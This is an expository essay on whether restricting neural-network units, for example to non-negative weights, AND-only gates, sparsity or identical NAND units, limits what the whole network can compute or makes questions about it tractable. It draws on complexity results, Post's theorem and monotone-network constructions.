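# Why restricting local operations in neural networks may not restrict global expressiveness

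## What does it mean to restrict the parts of a network, and what is that meant to guarantee?

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made up of many small ones, called units or neurons. Each unit takes in several numbers and puts out one, and the outputs of some units serve as inputs to others. Training adjusts the numbers inside the units until the network does its task well. Nobody writes down how the network does the task, so even the people who built a very capable network can find it hard to understand.

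One response is to restrict the units. If each unit could compute only something a person can easily understand, such as a logical AND or a sum with no negative weights, the whole network might be easier to understand too. Whether it would be depends on how simple functions combine. Logicians and complexity theorists had learned a lot about this before anyone trained a large network.

### Units, weights and layers

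A unit multiplies each input by a number called its weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. With inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ, bias b and activation function φ, the output is φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Two activation functions are enough for most purposes. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The threshold function returns 1 if the total reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. A unit with this activation is called a threshold unit or, in older terminology, a perceptron.

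The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* has an example small enough to run by hand. Three inputs x, y and z are each 0 or 1, and the network should return y when x is 1 and z when x is 0. Three units are enough:

- h₁ = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x + z)
- output = 1 if 10h₁ + 10h₂ − 5 ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The textbook uses a smooth S-shaped curve at the output instead of a threshold. If x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, then h₁ = ReLU(1) = 1 and h₂ = ReLU(−1) = 0, so the total is 5 and the output is 1, the value of y. If x is 0 instead, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, so the total is −5 and the output is 0, the value of z.

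The units h₁ and h₂ form a hidden layer, and the last unit forms the output layer. Depth here means the number of hidden layers and size means the total number of units, so this network has depth 1 and size 3. Other authors count layers differently, and Grosse warns in the lecture notes *Multilayer Perceptrons* that a network with one hidden layer may be called a one-layer, two-layer or three-layer network.

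### Rules for the parts

A component constraint is a rule that each unit or layer must obey regardless of the rest of the network. In the small network, a ban on negative weights rules out h₂, which has weight −1 on x. Requiring every unit to compute an AND allows h₁, which is 1 exactly when x and y are both 1, but rules out h₂ ("not x, and z") and the output unit, which is an OR. Requiring each unit to be linear, with no activation function, rules out all three. A limit of two inputs per unit rules out none of them, since each has exactly two.

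Researchers have tried several such rules on trained networks. *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (2018) proposed non-negative weights on the grounds that people analyse complicated things by breaking them into parts, and that weights that can only add encourage a network to do the same. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) states the rule exactly: every weight is at least zero, the activation function never decreases, and the biases can take any value. The biases are left free because a unit needs a negative bias to compute an AND.

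More recent work limits the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. The part of a sparse network needed for a simple task was roughly 16 times smaller than the part needed in an ordinary network with the same overall error. However, sparse models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the best ordinary ones. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually.

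The best-known argument that restricting a network's parts should help us understand the whole comes from Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of input features, so nobody can understand it by going through its behaviour case by case. The same is true of a computer program, but programmers can read its code, which is a short description of what the program does on all inputs. A network's weights are also a short description, at least compared with a table of all its behaviour. But a weight is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what the two units it connects stand for, just as the line of code y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Olah concludes that for people to understand a network, the activity inside it has to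 break up into pieces they can understand independently, which is what component constraints are meant to force.

Olah expected reverse engineering a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program, even if the network's parts were readable. Readable parts are also hard to get. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that many attempts to train networks to have readable activations have reduced performance too much and have still not prevented superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units.

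### Simple, expressive and legible

A neural network might be called "simple" because each unit can do very little, because the whole network can compute only a limited set of functions, or because questions about the whole network take little effort to answer. Simple units don't guarantee either of the other two properties, and a network can have either one without simple units.

No single threshold unit can compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Grosse builds it from three threshold units. One detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output unit fires when the first is on and the second is off. The expressiveness of a kind of network is the set of functions that some network of that kind can compute or approximate. As XOR shows, this set can extend well beyond what a single unit can compute. Combining units does not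 always add expressiveness, though. A stack of linear layers of any depth is equivalent to one linear layer, because the weight matrices multiply into a single matrix.

Languages that can express the same functions can also differ in which questions about those functions are quick to answer. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares more than a dozen formal languages for writing Boolean functions, which take zeros and ones as input and return a zero or a one. Each language can express every Boolean function, but they differ in how long the descriptions get and which questions have fast algorithms. Two of the simplest are an OR of ANDs and an AND of ORs, where the inputs may appear negated. An OR of ANDs can be 1 if at least one of its ANDs doesn't contradict itself, which is quick to check. Arranging the same kinds of gates as an AND of ORs turns this question into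 satisfiability, the standard example of a hard problem.

A representation can also be easy to read but hard to answer questions about, or the reverse. Darwiche and Marquis note that the AND of ORs is popular with people who write and read formulas by hand, while the languages that support the most questions are unsuitable for humans to interpret. The three-unit network above can also be hard to read. In the textbook, training it on the eight possible inputs instead of setting the weights by hand produced h₁ = ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74), and the other two units were just as hard to read. The network was right to within 1%, but according to the textbook, it is difficult to explain why it works. Anyone can still answer any question about it by tabulating the eight cases. With 300 inputs, the table would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, so it matters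 whether questions can be answered without building it.

### What a legibility guarantee is

A legibility guarantee is a proof that a stated question about the whole network can be answered within a stated limit on effort. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding more loosely, as using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. Their definition is closer to what people want, but nobody can prove a theorem about it. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) chose questions a person might ask about a model and proved how the effort of answering them grows with the model's size. They say that this is not the definitive notion of interpretability, which by most definitions involves a human.

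The computational problems below differ in difficulty. We call an algorithm "fast" if its number of steps grows only as a power of the model's size. An NP-complete problem is as hard as satisfiability, and if P ≠ NP, as nearly all complexity theorists assume, no algorithm for it is fast in every case. A coNP-complete problem is the complement of an NP-complete one, so answering yes requires establishing that no counterexample exists. Problems in the class #P involve counting solutions, and those in Σ₂ᵖ involve one hard search inside another.

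| Question | Answer for the small network | One threshold unit | A network of ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the output ever be 1? | Yes | Fast | NP-complete |
| On how many inputs is it 1? | 4 of 8 | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Do these input values settle the output, whatever the rest are? | x = y = 1 do | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | For (1, 1, 0): x and y | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
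| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | For (1, 1, 0): set y to 0 | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this input irrelevant everywhere? | No, all three matter | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| What is the largest total before the final threshold? | 5 | Fast | NP-hard |

Barceló and colleagues proved how much computation is needed for counting, for settling the output and for finding the smallest change that flips it. The smallest change is easy to find for a single threshold unit because each input contributes separately to the total. Inputs can be flipped in order of how much each flip lowers the total, largest first, until the output changes. For example, a unit with weights 3, −5 and −2, no bias and a threshold at zero has a total of 1 on the input (1, 0, 1), so it outputs 1. Flipping the first input lowers the total by 3, flipping the second lowers it by 5, and flipping the third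 raises it by 2. Flipping the second input alone brings the total to −4 and the output to 0, and no search could find a smaller change. Inside a deeper network, an input has no fixed contribution of this kind, since its effect depends on the values of the other inputs.

Some questions are hard to answer even about a single threshold unit. Counting the inputs that switch it on is #P-complete when the weights are large numbers, though Barceló and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can approximate the count to any desired accuracy, which is not possible for ReLU networks under standard assumptions. Checking whether an input is irrelevant is also hard, which follows from a result in *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025). *Additive Models Explained* studies sums of one-input functions, which many practitioners regard as interpretable by construction. When the inputs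 are zeros and ones, such a sum with a threshold at the end is a threshold unit. An input with a small weight matters only if the other inputs can bring the total close enough to the threshold for that weight to change the output, and finding out whether they can is a hard search. For smooth functions of continuous inputs, the same question can be answered quickly. A guarantee that a model is interpretable therefore has to specify which question it covers and for what kind of input.

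*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) sorts questions about a model's predictions by whether they concern one prediction or all of them, and by whether they are about what suffices for an answer or what would change it. Most are NP-hard in general, but there are some surprising exceptions. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives fast algorithms, even for neural networks, for some explanations of a model's overall behaviour where explaining a single prediction remains hard. Part of that result holds only for a fixed sample of data, which is a weaker guarantee than one covering every possible input.

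All these costs are worst cases, and a particular trained network may be far easier. Levesque and Brachman (1985) faced the same objection when they argued, in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, that correct reasoning gets harder as a language gets more expressive. They replied with the example of a robot that has to know whether it is raining before it can act. Its reasoning might be quick enough on average, but nobody could promise that, because nobody could characterise the average case. That reply seems right for anyone who wants a guarantee, though the worst case matters much less to someone who only wants to understand one network.

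### The argument in premises

The following argument is the case against relying on simple parts. In premises 2 and 3, a "Boolean circuit" is any arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops.

1. Each part is simple: for a single unit that obeys the constraint, the question at issue has a fast answer.
2. Composition can rebuild complex functions: for any Boolean circuit there is an equivalent network of units that obey the constraint, it is not much larger than the circuit, and a fast procedure finds it.
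3. For Boolean circuits in general, the question has no fast answer.
4. Therefore the simplicity of the parts does not by itself bound the effort of answering the question about the whole.

Premise 3 depends on the question, not the constraint, and it holds for every question in the table if P ≠ NP. Premise 1 depends on both, as the counting example shows.

The choice of constraint matters most for premise 2. Barceló and colleagues prove this premise for ordinary ReLU units by constructing logic gates. ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT, ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes AND, and OR is a NOT applied to an AND of NOTs. Limiting the number of inputs per unit doesn't change this, because a chain of two-input ANDs can replace one large AND. So a cap on connections per unit can't provide a guarantee on its own, even if it makes trained networks easier to read.

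The words "not much larger" in premise 2 matter because hardness carries over from circuits to networks only when the rebuilding is compact. Grosse shows that one hidden layer of threshold units can compute any function of D binary inputs, with a separate hidden unit to recognise each of the 2ᴰ possible inputs. Such a network is fully expressive, but it is only a lookup table, and every question in the list can be answered in time proportional to some power of its enormous size.

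Other constraints make premise 2 false. A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. AND units alone can't produce every Boolean function, by a theorem of Emil Post's. Units with non-negative weights and a non-decreasing activation can't produce NOT, unless the network receives 1 − x as well as x. Small changes to a constraint can matter a lot. Brachman and Levesque (1984) similarly found, in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, that the amount of computation needed for inference was "perilously sensitive" to small changes in the language used to describe concepts.

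A constraint that breaks premise 2 may still not deliver legibility. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies models that vote, and a vote among threshold units is a network with one hidden layer. Two such units fall far short of computing every function, yet with only two, finding the smallest change is already NP-complete. Suppose one unit fires when a weighted sum is at least some target and the other when it is at most the target. Both fire only when the sum equals the target, and deciding whether any choice of inputs achieves that is a well-known hard problem. Shrinking the parts doesn't help either, since a vote among many models of constant size is just as hard. Capping the number of voters did help, but only when the voters were decision trees, which test one input at a time and end in a leaf with the answer. With k trees of m leaves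 each, there are at most mᵏ combinations of leaves to check, so for a fixed, small k most of the questions can be answered quickly, however large the trees.

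## Can units that only compute AND be stacked into every logical function?

Units that only compute AND can't be stacked into every logical function unless something else in the network supplies negation. A network made only of AND units can only compute ANDs, however many layers it has. But networks of NAND units, which reverse the output of AND, can compute every Boolean function. NAND is about as easy to understand as AND, so a gate's simplicity is a poor guide to what can be built from it. That depends on whether the gate has a property that is preserved when gates feed into one another.

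### Threshold units as logic gates

The idea of treating neurons as logic gates comes from McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. A neuron either fires or doesn't, so they matched each neuron with a statement that is true when the neuron fires. Their model neuron fires if enough of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory inputs is. Modern threshold units have negative weights instead of this absolute veto. As Dehghani (2026) points out in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, the two are equivalent only if the negative weights are large enough to outweigh all the excitation. One threshold unit can compute any of these gates:

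| Gate | The unit outputs 1 when | In words |
|---|---|---|
| x AND y | x + y ≥ 2 | both are 1 |
| x OR y | x + y ≥ 1 | at least one is 1 |
| NOT x | −x ≥ 0 | x is 0 |
| x AND NOT y | x − y ≥ 1 | x is 1 and y is 0 |
| x NAND y | −x − y ≥ −1 | they are not both 1 |

AND and OR have the same weights and differ only in the threshold. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) uses a general version of this fact to extract logical formulas from networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Its units clip their total to the range from 0 to 1 instead of applying a threshold. A weight of −1 negates its input, and a suitable bias makes the unit an AND or an OR. With weight 1 on x and −1 on y, the unit computes "x and not y" if the bias is 0 and "x or not y" if the bias is 1.

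A single ReLU unit can compute an AND but not an OR, as Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) prove in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*. To compute an OR, the unit must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so its bias b is at most 0. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so each weight must be 1 − b. When both inputs are 1, the output is then 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2 when it should be 1.

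### Why ANDs of ANDs are only ANDs

Suppose one unit computes x AND y, and a second computes the AND of that result and z. The second unit is on exactly when x, y and z are all 1, so it computes a larger AND. The same happens at any depth. If one unit is on exactly when all the inputs in a set A are 1, and another is on exactly when all the inputs in a set B are 1, then the AND of the two units is on exactly when every input in either set is 1.

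A pure AND network can compute only the AND of some non-empty set of its inputs. Three inputs have 7 such sets, so the network can compute 7 of the 256 functions that an eight-row truth table can define. With n inputs, it can compute 2ⁿ − 1 functions out of 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

A network like this is fully interpretable. Tracing the connections back from the output gives a list of the inputs it depends on. With that list, we can answer every question we asked about the small network in the previous section. If k of the n inputs are on the list, the output is 1 on exactly 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ inputs. But a single AND unit connected to those k inputs would compute the same function, so stacking more units adds nothing.

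The claim that ANDs can build every logical function makes sense if the network can also combine them in another way. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a set of research notes on how networks might compute with more features than they have units, correctly states that any Boolean function is a linear combination of ANDs. For example, x OR y equals x + y − (x AND y), and x XOR y equals x + y − 2(x AND y). The minus signs supply the negation that AND lacks. But a weighted sum of ANDs is not itself an AND, so the unit that computes the sum breaks the AND-only rule.

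Adding OR gates doesn't provide negation either. Switching an input from 0 to 1 can turn an AND or an OR on but never off, so the same is true of any network made of them. Networks with both gates can compute 18 functions of three inputs, up from 7 with AND alone.

### Adding negation

Units that compute AND can be stacked into every logical function once NOT is also available. By De Morgan's law, at least one of two statements is true exactly when they aren't both false, so OR can be built by applying NOT to an AND of NOTs. Barceló and colleagues use this construction. Ghoukasian and Kratsios also use it to compute OR with two ReLU units in a row, as ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)). The inner unit outputs 1 only when x and y are both 0, and the outer unit negates that output.

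Negation doesn't need its own units, because negative weights can negate inputs. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) describes how to turn an AND unit into an OR unit without changing the network's function, by flipping the signs of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights and taking the complement of its bias. So a rule that every unit must compute an AND is ambiguous about whether inputs can be negated. If they can't, the whole network is equivalent to a single AND gate. If they can, NOT x counts as an AND with one negated input, and the rule excludes no Boolean function.

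NAND combines AND and NOT in one gate. The online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* builds it, in the chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, from a unit with two weights of −2 and a bias of 3. The total is 3 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and −1 when both are, so the unit is off only in the last case. The other gates follow:

- NOT x = x NAND x
- x AND y = (x NAND y) NAND (x NAND y)
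- x OR y = (x NAND x) NAND (y NAND y)

NOT takes one NAND unit, AND takes two, and OR takes three. Replacing each gate in a circuit of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates with NAND units therefore produces a network at most three times as large. So premise 2 of the argument against relying on simple parts holds for NAND units.

XOR is a good test case because no single threshold unit can compute it. Dehghani proves this by supposing that a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ does compute XOR. Each input alone must turn the unit on, so w₁ and w₂ are both at least θ. The unit must be off when both inputs are 0, so θ is greater than 0. Then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit is wrongly on when both inputs are 1.

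Four NAND units can do it:

- a = x NAND y
- b = x NAND a
- c = y NAND a
- output = b NAND c

| x | y | a | b | c | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When a is 1, b is NOT x and c is NOT y, so the output is x OR y. When x and y are both 1, a is 0, so b and c are 1 and the output is 0.

All four units have the same weights and the same bias. A fifth identical unit, whose two inputs are both a, computes x AND y. Together the five units add two one-digit binary numbers, with XOR giving the sum digit and AND giving the carry. Larger adders need only more copies of the unit. Making every unit identical is about as strict as a constraint on components can be, yet even someone who understands the unit completely can't tell what such a network does without looking at the wiring.

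### Two levels for any truth table

Finding the four-NAND circuit takes some ingenuity, but the method behind Grosse's lookup-table network works for every Boolean function. In terms of gates, it uses one AND for each row of the truth table where the output should be 1. Each AND has a NOT on every input that is 0 in its row, so it outputs 1 only for that row. An OR then combines the ANDs. The result is called the disjunctive normal form.

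The three-input function from the previous section, which returns y when x is 1 and z when x is 0, should output 1 in rows 001, 011, 110 and 111 of its truth table, with the inputs in the order x, y, z. A threshold unit can recognise a row if it has weight 1 on each input that is 1 in the row, weight −1 on each input that is 0, and a threshold equal to the number of ones. For the row 011, the condition is −x + y + z ≥ 2. Four such units and an OR unit compute the function, but three units are enough. The rows 110 and 111 differ only in z, so "x and y" covers both of them, and "not x, and z" covers the other two. These two ANDs and an OR are the three units that the textbook set by hand.

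De Morgan's law also gives the conjunctive normal form, which is an AND of ORs. Either form can be far shorter than the other. For example, suppose a function outputs 1 when each of n pairs of inputs contains at least one 1. An AND of ORs needs n ORs to express this function, one per pair, while an OR of ANDs needs 2ⁿ ANDs, one for each way of choosing an input from every pair.

The university course chapter *Building Logic from Neurons* gives n + 2ⁿ + 1 threshold units as the maximum size of the disjunctive normal form, and some functions do need exponentially many units in this form. The XOR of n inputs, for example, is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, which is true of half the rows in its truth table. Each of those rows needs its own AND, because an AND that ignored one of the inputs would stay on when that input flipped, while the XOR would change. With 20 inputs, the disjunctive normal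 form therefore needs 524,288 ANDs, while a chain of 19 four-NAND circuits computes the same function with 76 units.

Even when the normal form is small, nothing in the recipe shows that training would find it, as Dehghani notes.

### Post's theorem

AND networks are limited because an AND of ANDs is another AND. In general, a set of functions is closed under composition if feeding its members into one another never produces a function outside the set. Emil Post found every closed set of Boolean functions and published the list in 1941. Böhler, Creignou and colleagues give a modern account of it in *Playing with Boolean Blocks, Part I*, including a test for whether a set of gates is functionally complete, meaning that circuits of those gates can compute every Boolean function. A set of gates passes unless all of its gates belong to the same one of five classes:

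- 0-preserving: when every input is 0, the output is 0.
- 1-preserving: when every input is 1, the output is 1.
- Monotone: switching an input from 0 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to 0.
- Self-dual: reversing all the inputs at once always reverses the output. A majority vote among three inputs has this property.
- Affine: the output is the XOR of some of the inputs, or the reverse of that. Equivalently, flipping any given input either always changes the output or never does.

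| Gate | 0-preserving | 1-preserving | Monotone | Self-dual | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| OR | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| NOT | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| XOR | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| x AND NOT y | yes | no | no | no | no |
| NAND | no | no | no | no | no |

A set of gates fails the test if some column has a "yes" for every gate in the set. AND alone fails because it has a "yes" in three columns. Adding OR doesn't help, because OR has a "yes" in the same three. AND together with NOT passes, because no column has a "yes" for both.

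XOR alone fails in two columns. AND and XOR together still fail in one, because both are 0-preserving. Adding a constant 1 completes the set, since x XOR 1 is NOT x. Ghoukasian and Kratsios's training method produces a ReLU network and an equivalent circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates. These gates are all 0-preserving, so the circuit also needs negated inputs, which the method allows. They chose the gates partly because "and" and the exclusive "or" are natural in everyday reasoning, and they left out majority votes because those are harder for people to interpret. The circuit shows which gate each small group of units computes and how the gates connect. But because the gates and negated inputs together are functionally complete, the choice of gates doesn't limit how complicated the circuit can be.

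NAND passes the test on its own. It outputs 1 when both inputs are 0 and 0 when both are 1, which rules out the 0-preserving, 1-preserving and monotone classes. It outputs 1 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so flipping both inputs doesn't always flip the output. Flipping one input changes the output only if the other is 1, so NAND isn't affine.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove because each class is closed. For example, if every gate is 0-preserving and all the network's inputs are 0, then every gate in the first layer outputs 0, and so does every gate in each later layer, up to the output. For the other direction, we assume that for each of the five classes, the set contains a gate outside it, and we build NOT and AND in three steps.

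1. Connect every input of the gate that isn't 0-preserving to the same signal x. The result outputs 1 when x is 0, so it is either NOT or a constant 1. The gate that isn't 1-preserving gives either NOT or a constant 0 in the same way.
2. If this produced both constants, use the gate that isn't monotone. For some setting of its other inputs, switching one input from 0 to 1 turns it off. Fixing the others with constants leaves a NOT. If the first step produced NOT instead, use the gate that isn't self-dual. On some input, reversing everything leaves its output unchanged. Connect x wherever that input has a 1, and NOT x wherever it has a 0. The output is now the same whatever x is, which gives one constant, and NOT gives the other.
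3. Finally, take the gate that isn't affine. With the right constants on all but two of its inputs, it becomes a two-input gate whose truth table has an odd number of ones. Every such gate is an AND with some of its inputs or its output reversed, and NOT can undo the reversals.

The first neural networks belonged to the 0-preserving class. McCulloch and Pitts built them out of OR, AND and "and not" units, which all have a "yes" in that column. Every threshold was positive, so a neuron with no active inputs did not fire. They proved that networks without loops could compute exactly those functions that are 0 when all the inputs are 0. One neuron could recognise any row of the truth table except the row of zeros, so the normal-form recipe worked for every function that didn't need that row. NOT and NAND need it, so these networks could not compute them. Dehghani obtains NOT by adding an input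 that is always on, and in modern units the bias serves the same purpose.

The gate x AND NOT y needs only the constant 1 to build every logical function. Böhler and colleagues show that x AND NOT (x AND NOT y) equals x AND y, and that setting x to 1 in x AND NOT y gives NOT y. Harry Lewis proved in 1979 that the ability to build this gate is also what makes satisfiability hard.

### Which restrictions on gates are binding

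Restricting a network's gates limits which logical functions it can compute only if all the permitted gates belong to a single class that is closed under composition and excludes some functions. Permitting only AND has this effect, because combining ANDs only produces more ANDs. Limiting gates to two inputs and making them all identical does not, because a network of two-input NANDs obeys both rules and can still compute every logical function.

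If units can have any bias, there are fewer ways to restrict them. A unit whose weights are all zero outputs a constant, and its bias determines which one. The constant 1 isn't 0-preserving, the constant 0 isn't 1-preserving, and neither is self-dual, so a restriction that still permits both constants can bind only by keeping every gate monotone or every gate affine. Post's full list has just seven closed classes that contain both constants:

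- all Boolean functions
- the monotone functions
- the affine functions
- ANDs and constants
- ORs and constants
- functions that depend on at most one input
- constants and functions that simply copy one input

The monotone functions are the only class here that includes both AND and OR and still leaves something out.

All of this assumes that signals between units are either 0 or 1. With even three possible values, there are uncountably many closed classes, so no list like Post's can exist. ReLU units can output any non-negative number, so for ordinary networks people have to find properties that composition preserves, and prove this separately for each one.

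## If every unit is monotone, where can negation come from?

A function is monotone if raising any of its inputs never lowers its output. Composing monotone functions always gives another monotone function, whatever numbers the units pass to one another. A threshold or ReLU unit with no negative weights is monotone, because raising an input can't lower the weighted sum and neither activation function ever decreases. Its bias can be negative because it doesn't depend on the inputs.

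Mikulincer and Reichman (2024), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, call a network of such units a monotone network. One of their example uses is predicting house prices. Larger houses typically cost more, but ordinary training can produce a network that sometimes predicts a lower price for a larger house, even if no pair of houses in the training data shows this. Checking a trained network for such cases is difficult, but non-negative weights rule them out in advance.

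If one input to the network increases and the others stay fixed, no unit in the first layer decreases, so no input to the second layer decreases. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the output cannot decrease either.

NOT x goes down when x goes up, so no monotone network that receives only x can compute it. If a network of monotone units computes a function that involves negation, the negation must come from the inputs, the output or an operation between the layers.

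### Supplying the opposite of each input

Suppose the network receives x′ = 1 − x and y′ = 1 − y alongside x and y. Then x XOR y equals (x AND y′) OR (x′ AND y), which takes three threshold units whose weights are all 1. This function is monotone in the four inputs, even though XOR is not monotone in x and y. Both can be true because raising x always lowers x′, so the proof above, which holds the other inputs fixed, does not apply to a change in x.

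If a network receives n Boolean inputs and their n complements, every valid setting contains exactly n ones. Changing inputs from 0 to 1 adds ones, so it can't turn one valid setting into another, and monotonicity doesn't restrict the outputs on valid settings. Fischer's *The Complexity of Negation-Limited Networks* uses this to turn any Boolean function f of n inputs into a monotone function of 2n inputs. The new function is 0 if fewer than n of the 2n inputs are 1, 1 if more than n are, and f(x) if exactly n are, where x is the original n inputs. Raising an input always increases the number of ones, so the output can't fall.

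This proves that a monotone version exists, but not that it is small. To bound its size, Fischer takes any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates and pushes the negations down to the inputs. Next to each AND or OR gate, we add a second gate that computes the opposite. By De Morgan's law, the opposite of an AND is the OR of its inputs' opposites, and vice versa, so each pair has one AND and one OR. NOT gates are no longer needed, because we can swap the wires carrying a value and its opposite instead. The only negations left are those of the original inputs, and the circuit has at most doubled in size.

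Sometimes it doesn't grow at all. The XOR circuit made of four NAND gates becomes:

- a = x′ OR y′
- b′ = x AND a
- c′ = y AND a
- output = b′ OR c′

This circuit also has four gates, all monotone. So threshold units with non-negative weights can compactly rebuild any circuit once the network receives complemented inputs, as premise 2 of the argument against relying on simple parts requires.

*Non-negative isomorphic neural networks for photonic neuromorphic accelerators* (Kirtas, Passalis and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar method to trained networks. It makes their weights non-negative because many chips that compute with light cannot easily represent negative numbers. Wherever a unit has a negative weight −w on an input x, the method replaces −wx with w(a − x) − wa, where a is an upper bound on x. The weight on a − x is positive, and the constant −wa is added to the bias. In the small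 network from the first section, h₂ = ReLU(−x + z) becomes ReLU(x′ + z − 1), where x′ = 1 − x. No other unit there has a negative weight, so one extra input makes the whole network satisfy the rule.

Kirtas and colleagues repeat this at every layer, so a hidden unit's output y also reaches the next layer as a − y wherever the old weight was negative. The converted networks performed as well as the originals on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, whereas earlier attempts to train non-negative networks directly had lost accuracy. The conversion loses none because it keeps the negation, moving the subtraction from the weights to the connections between units, where the restriction on weights doesn't apply.

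### The same trick for continuous inputs

Let f be a function of n inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose that f changes by at most L per unit change in any one input. Define a function of 2n inputs:

g(u, v) = f(u) + L(u₁ + … + uₙ + v₁ + … + vₙ) − Ln

Raising one of the u's by t lowers f(u) by at most Lt and raises the next term by Lt. Raising one of the v's only increases g. So g is monotone in all 2n inputs. If u = x and v = 1 − x, the u's and v's sum to n, the terms with L cancel, and g equals f(x).

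We can check this on f(x) = 1 − x, the continuous version of NOT. Here L = 1, so g(u, v) = (1 − u) + (u + v) − 1 = v, and the monotone version copies the complemented input. For f(x, y) = |x − y|, which agrees with XOR when the inputs are 0 or 1, g equals 2 max(u₁, u₂) + v₁ + v₂ − 2. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that monotone threshold networks can approximate every continuous monotone function on inputs between 0 and 1. With complemented inputs, they can therefore approximate any f of this kind.

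Control theorists use nearly the same formula. They call f mixed monotone if some function of two arguments rises in the first, falls in the second and equals f(x) when both arguments are x. In *On the mixed monotonicity of polynomial functions*, Tahir (2023) gives the one-variable example f(x) + L(x − y), which becomes g when y = 1 − v. Tahir also shows that composing mixed monotone functions gives a mixed monotone function, using two versions of every signal, much as Fischer does with gates.

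The property is so common that knowing f has it reveals little about f. Yang, Mickelin and Ozay (2018), in *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity*, show that every function with continuous partial derivatives has it on a closed and bounded region. They note that this can limit its usefulness for bounding f. If x lies between p and q, the one-variable formula puts f(x) between f(p) − L(q − p) and f(q) + L(q − p), but we could get these bounds from L without the formula.

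Complementing the inputs of a ReLU network with non-negative weights removes monotonicity but preserves convexity. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (Chen, Shi and Zhang, 2018) uses convex networks because it is easy to find the lowest point of a convex function. ReLU networks with non-negative weights are convex, but |u| = −u + 2ReLU(u) needs a negative weight. Chen and colleagues supply v = −u as an extra input and write v + 2ReLU(u) instead. The output can now fall as u rises, but it is still convex in u because −u is linear in u. Complementing the hidden units as well, as Kirtas and colleagues do, can also destroy convexity.

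### One negative weight at the output

A network that receives no complements can still compute non-monotone functions if its output unit is exempt from the rule. For example, x XOR y equals (x OR y) − (x AND y). In general, any f that changes by at most L per unit change in an input is the difference between two monotone functions:

f(x) = [f(x) + L(x₁ + … + xₙ)] − L(x₁ + … + xₙ)

One hidden unit can compute the sum of the inputs, and the output unit can give it the weight −L. The network then needs no other negative weight. So a rule that covers all the hidden units but not the output unit hardly restricts what the network can compute.

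Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, use only the first half of this formula. They limit the weights so that the network's slope in each input is never steeper than λ, then add λ times the sum of the inputs to its output. Nothing cancels the added term, so the result is monotone even though the units have weights of both signs. They built it for an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that must select particle collisions as they happen. The physicists wanted more unusual collisions to score higher, but an ordinary network had learned to reject some of the most unusual ones because detector faults often produce them.

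### Encodings that already contain complements

Sometimes the inputs already contain complements. A one-hot code has one input for each option, and exactly one input is 1. Suppose a lender's network receives income as three such inputs: low, middle and high. "Not low" is the same as "middle or high", so the network can compute it without a NOT. The score 3·low + 1·middle + 2·high has no negative weights, but it drops from 3 to 1 when income rises from low to middle.

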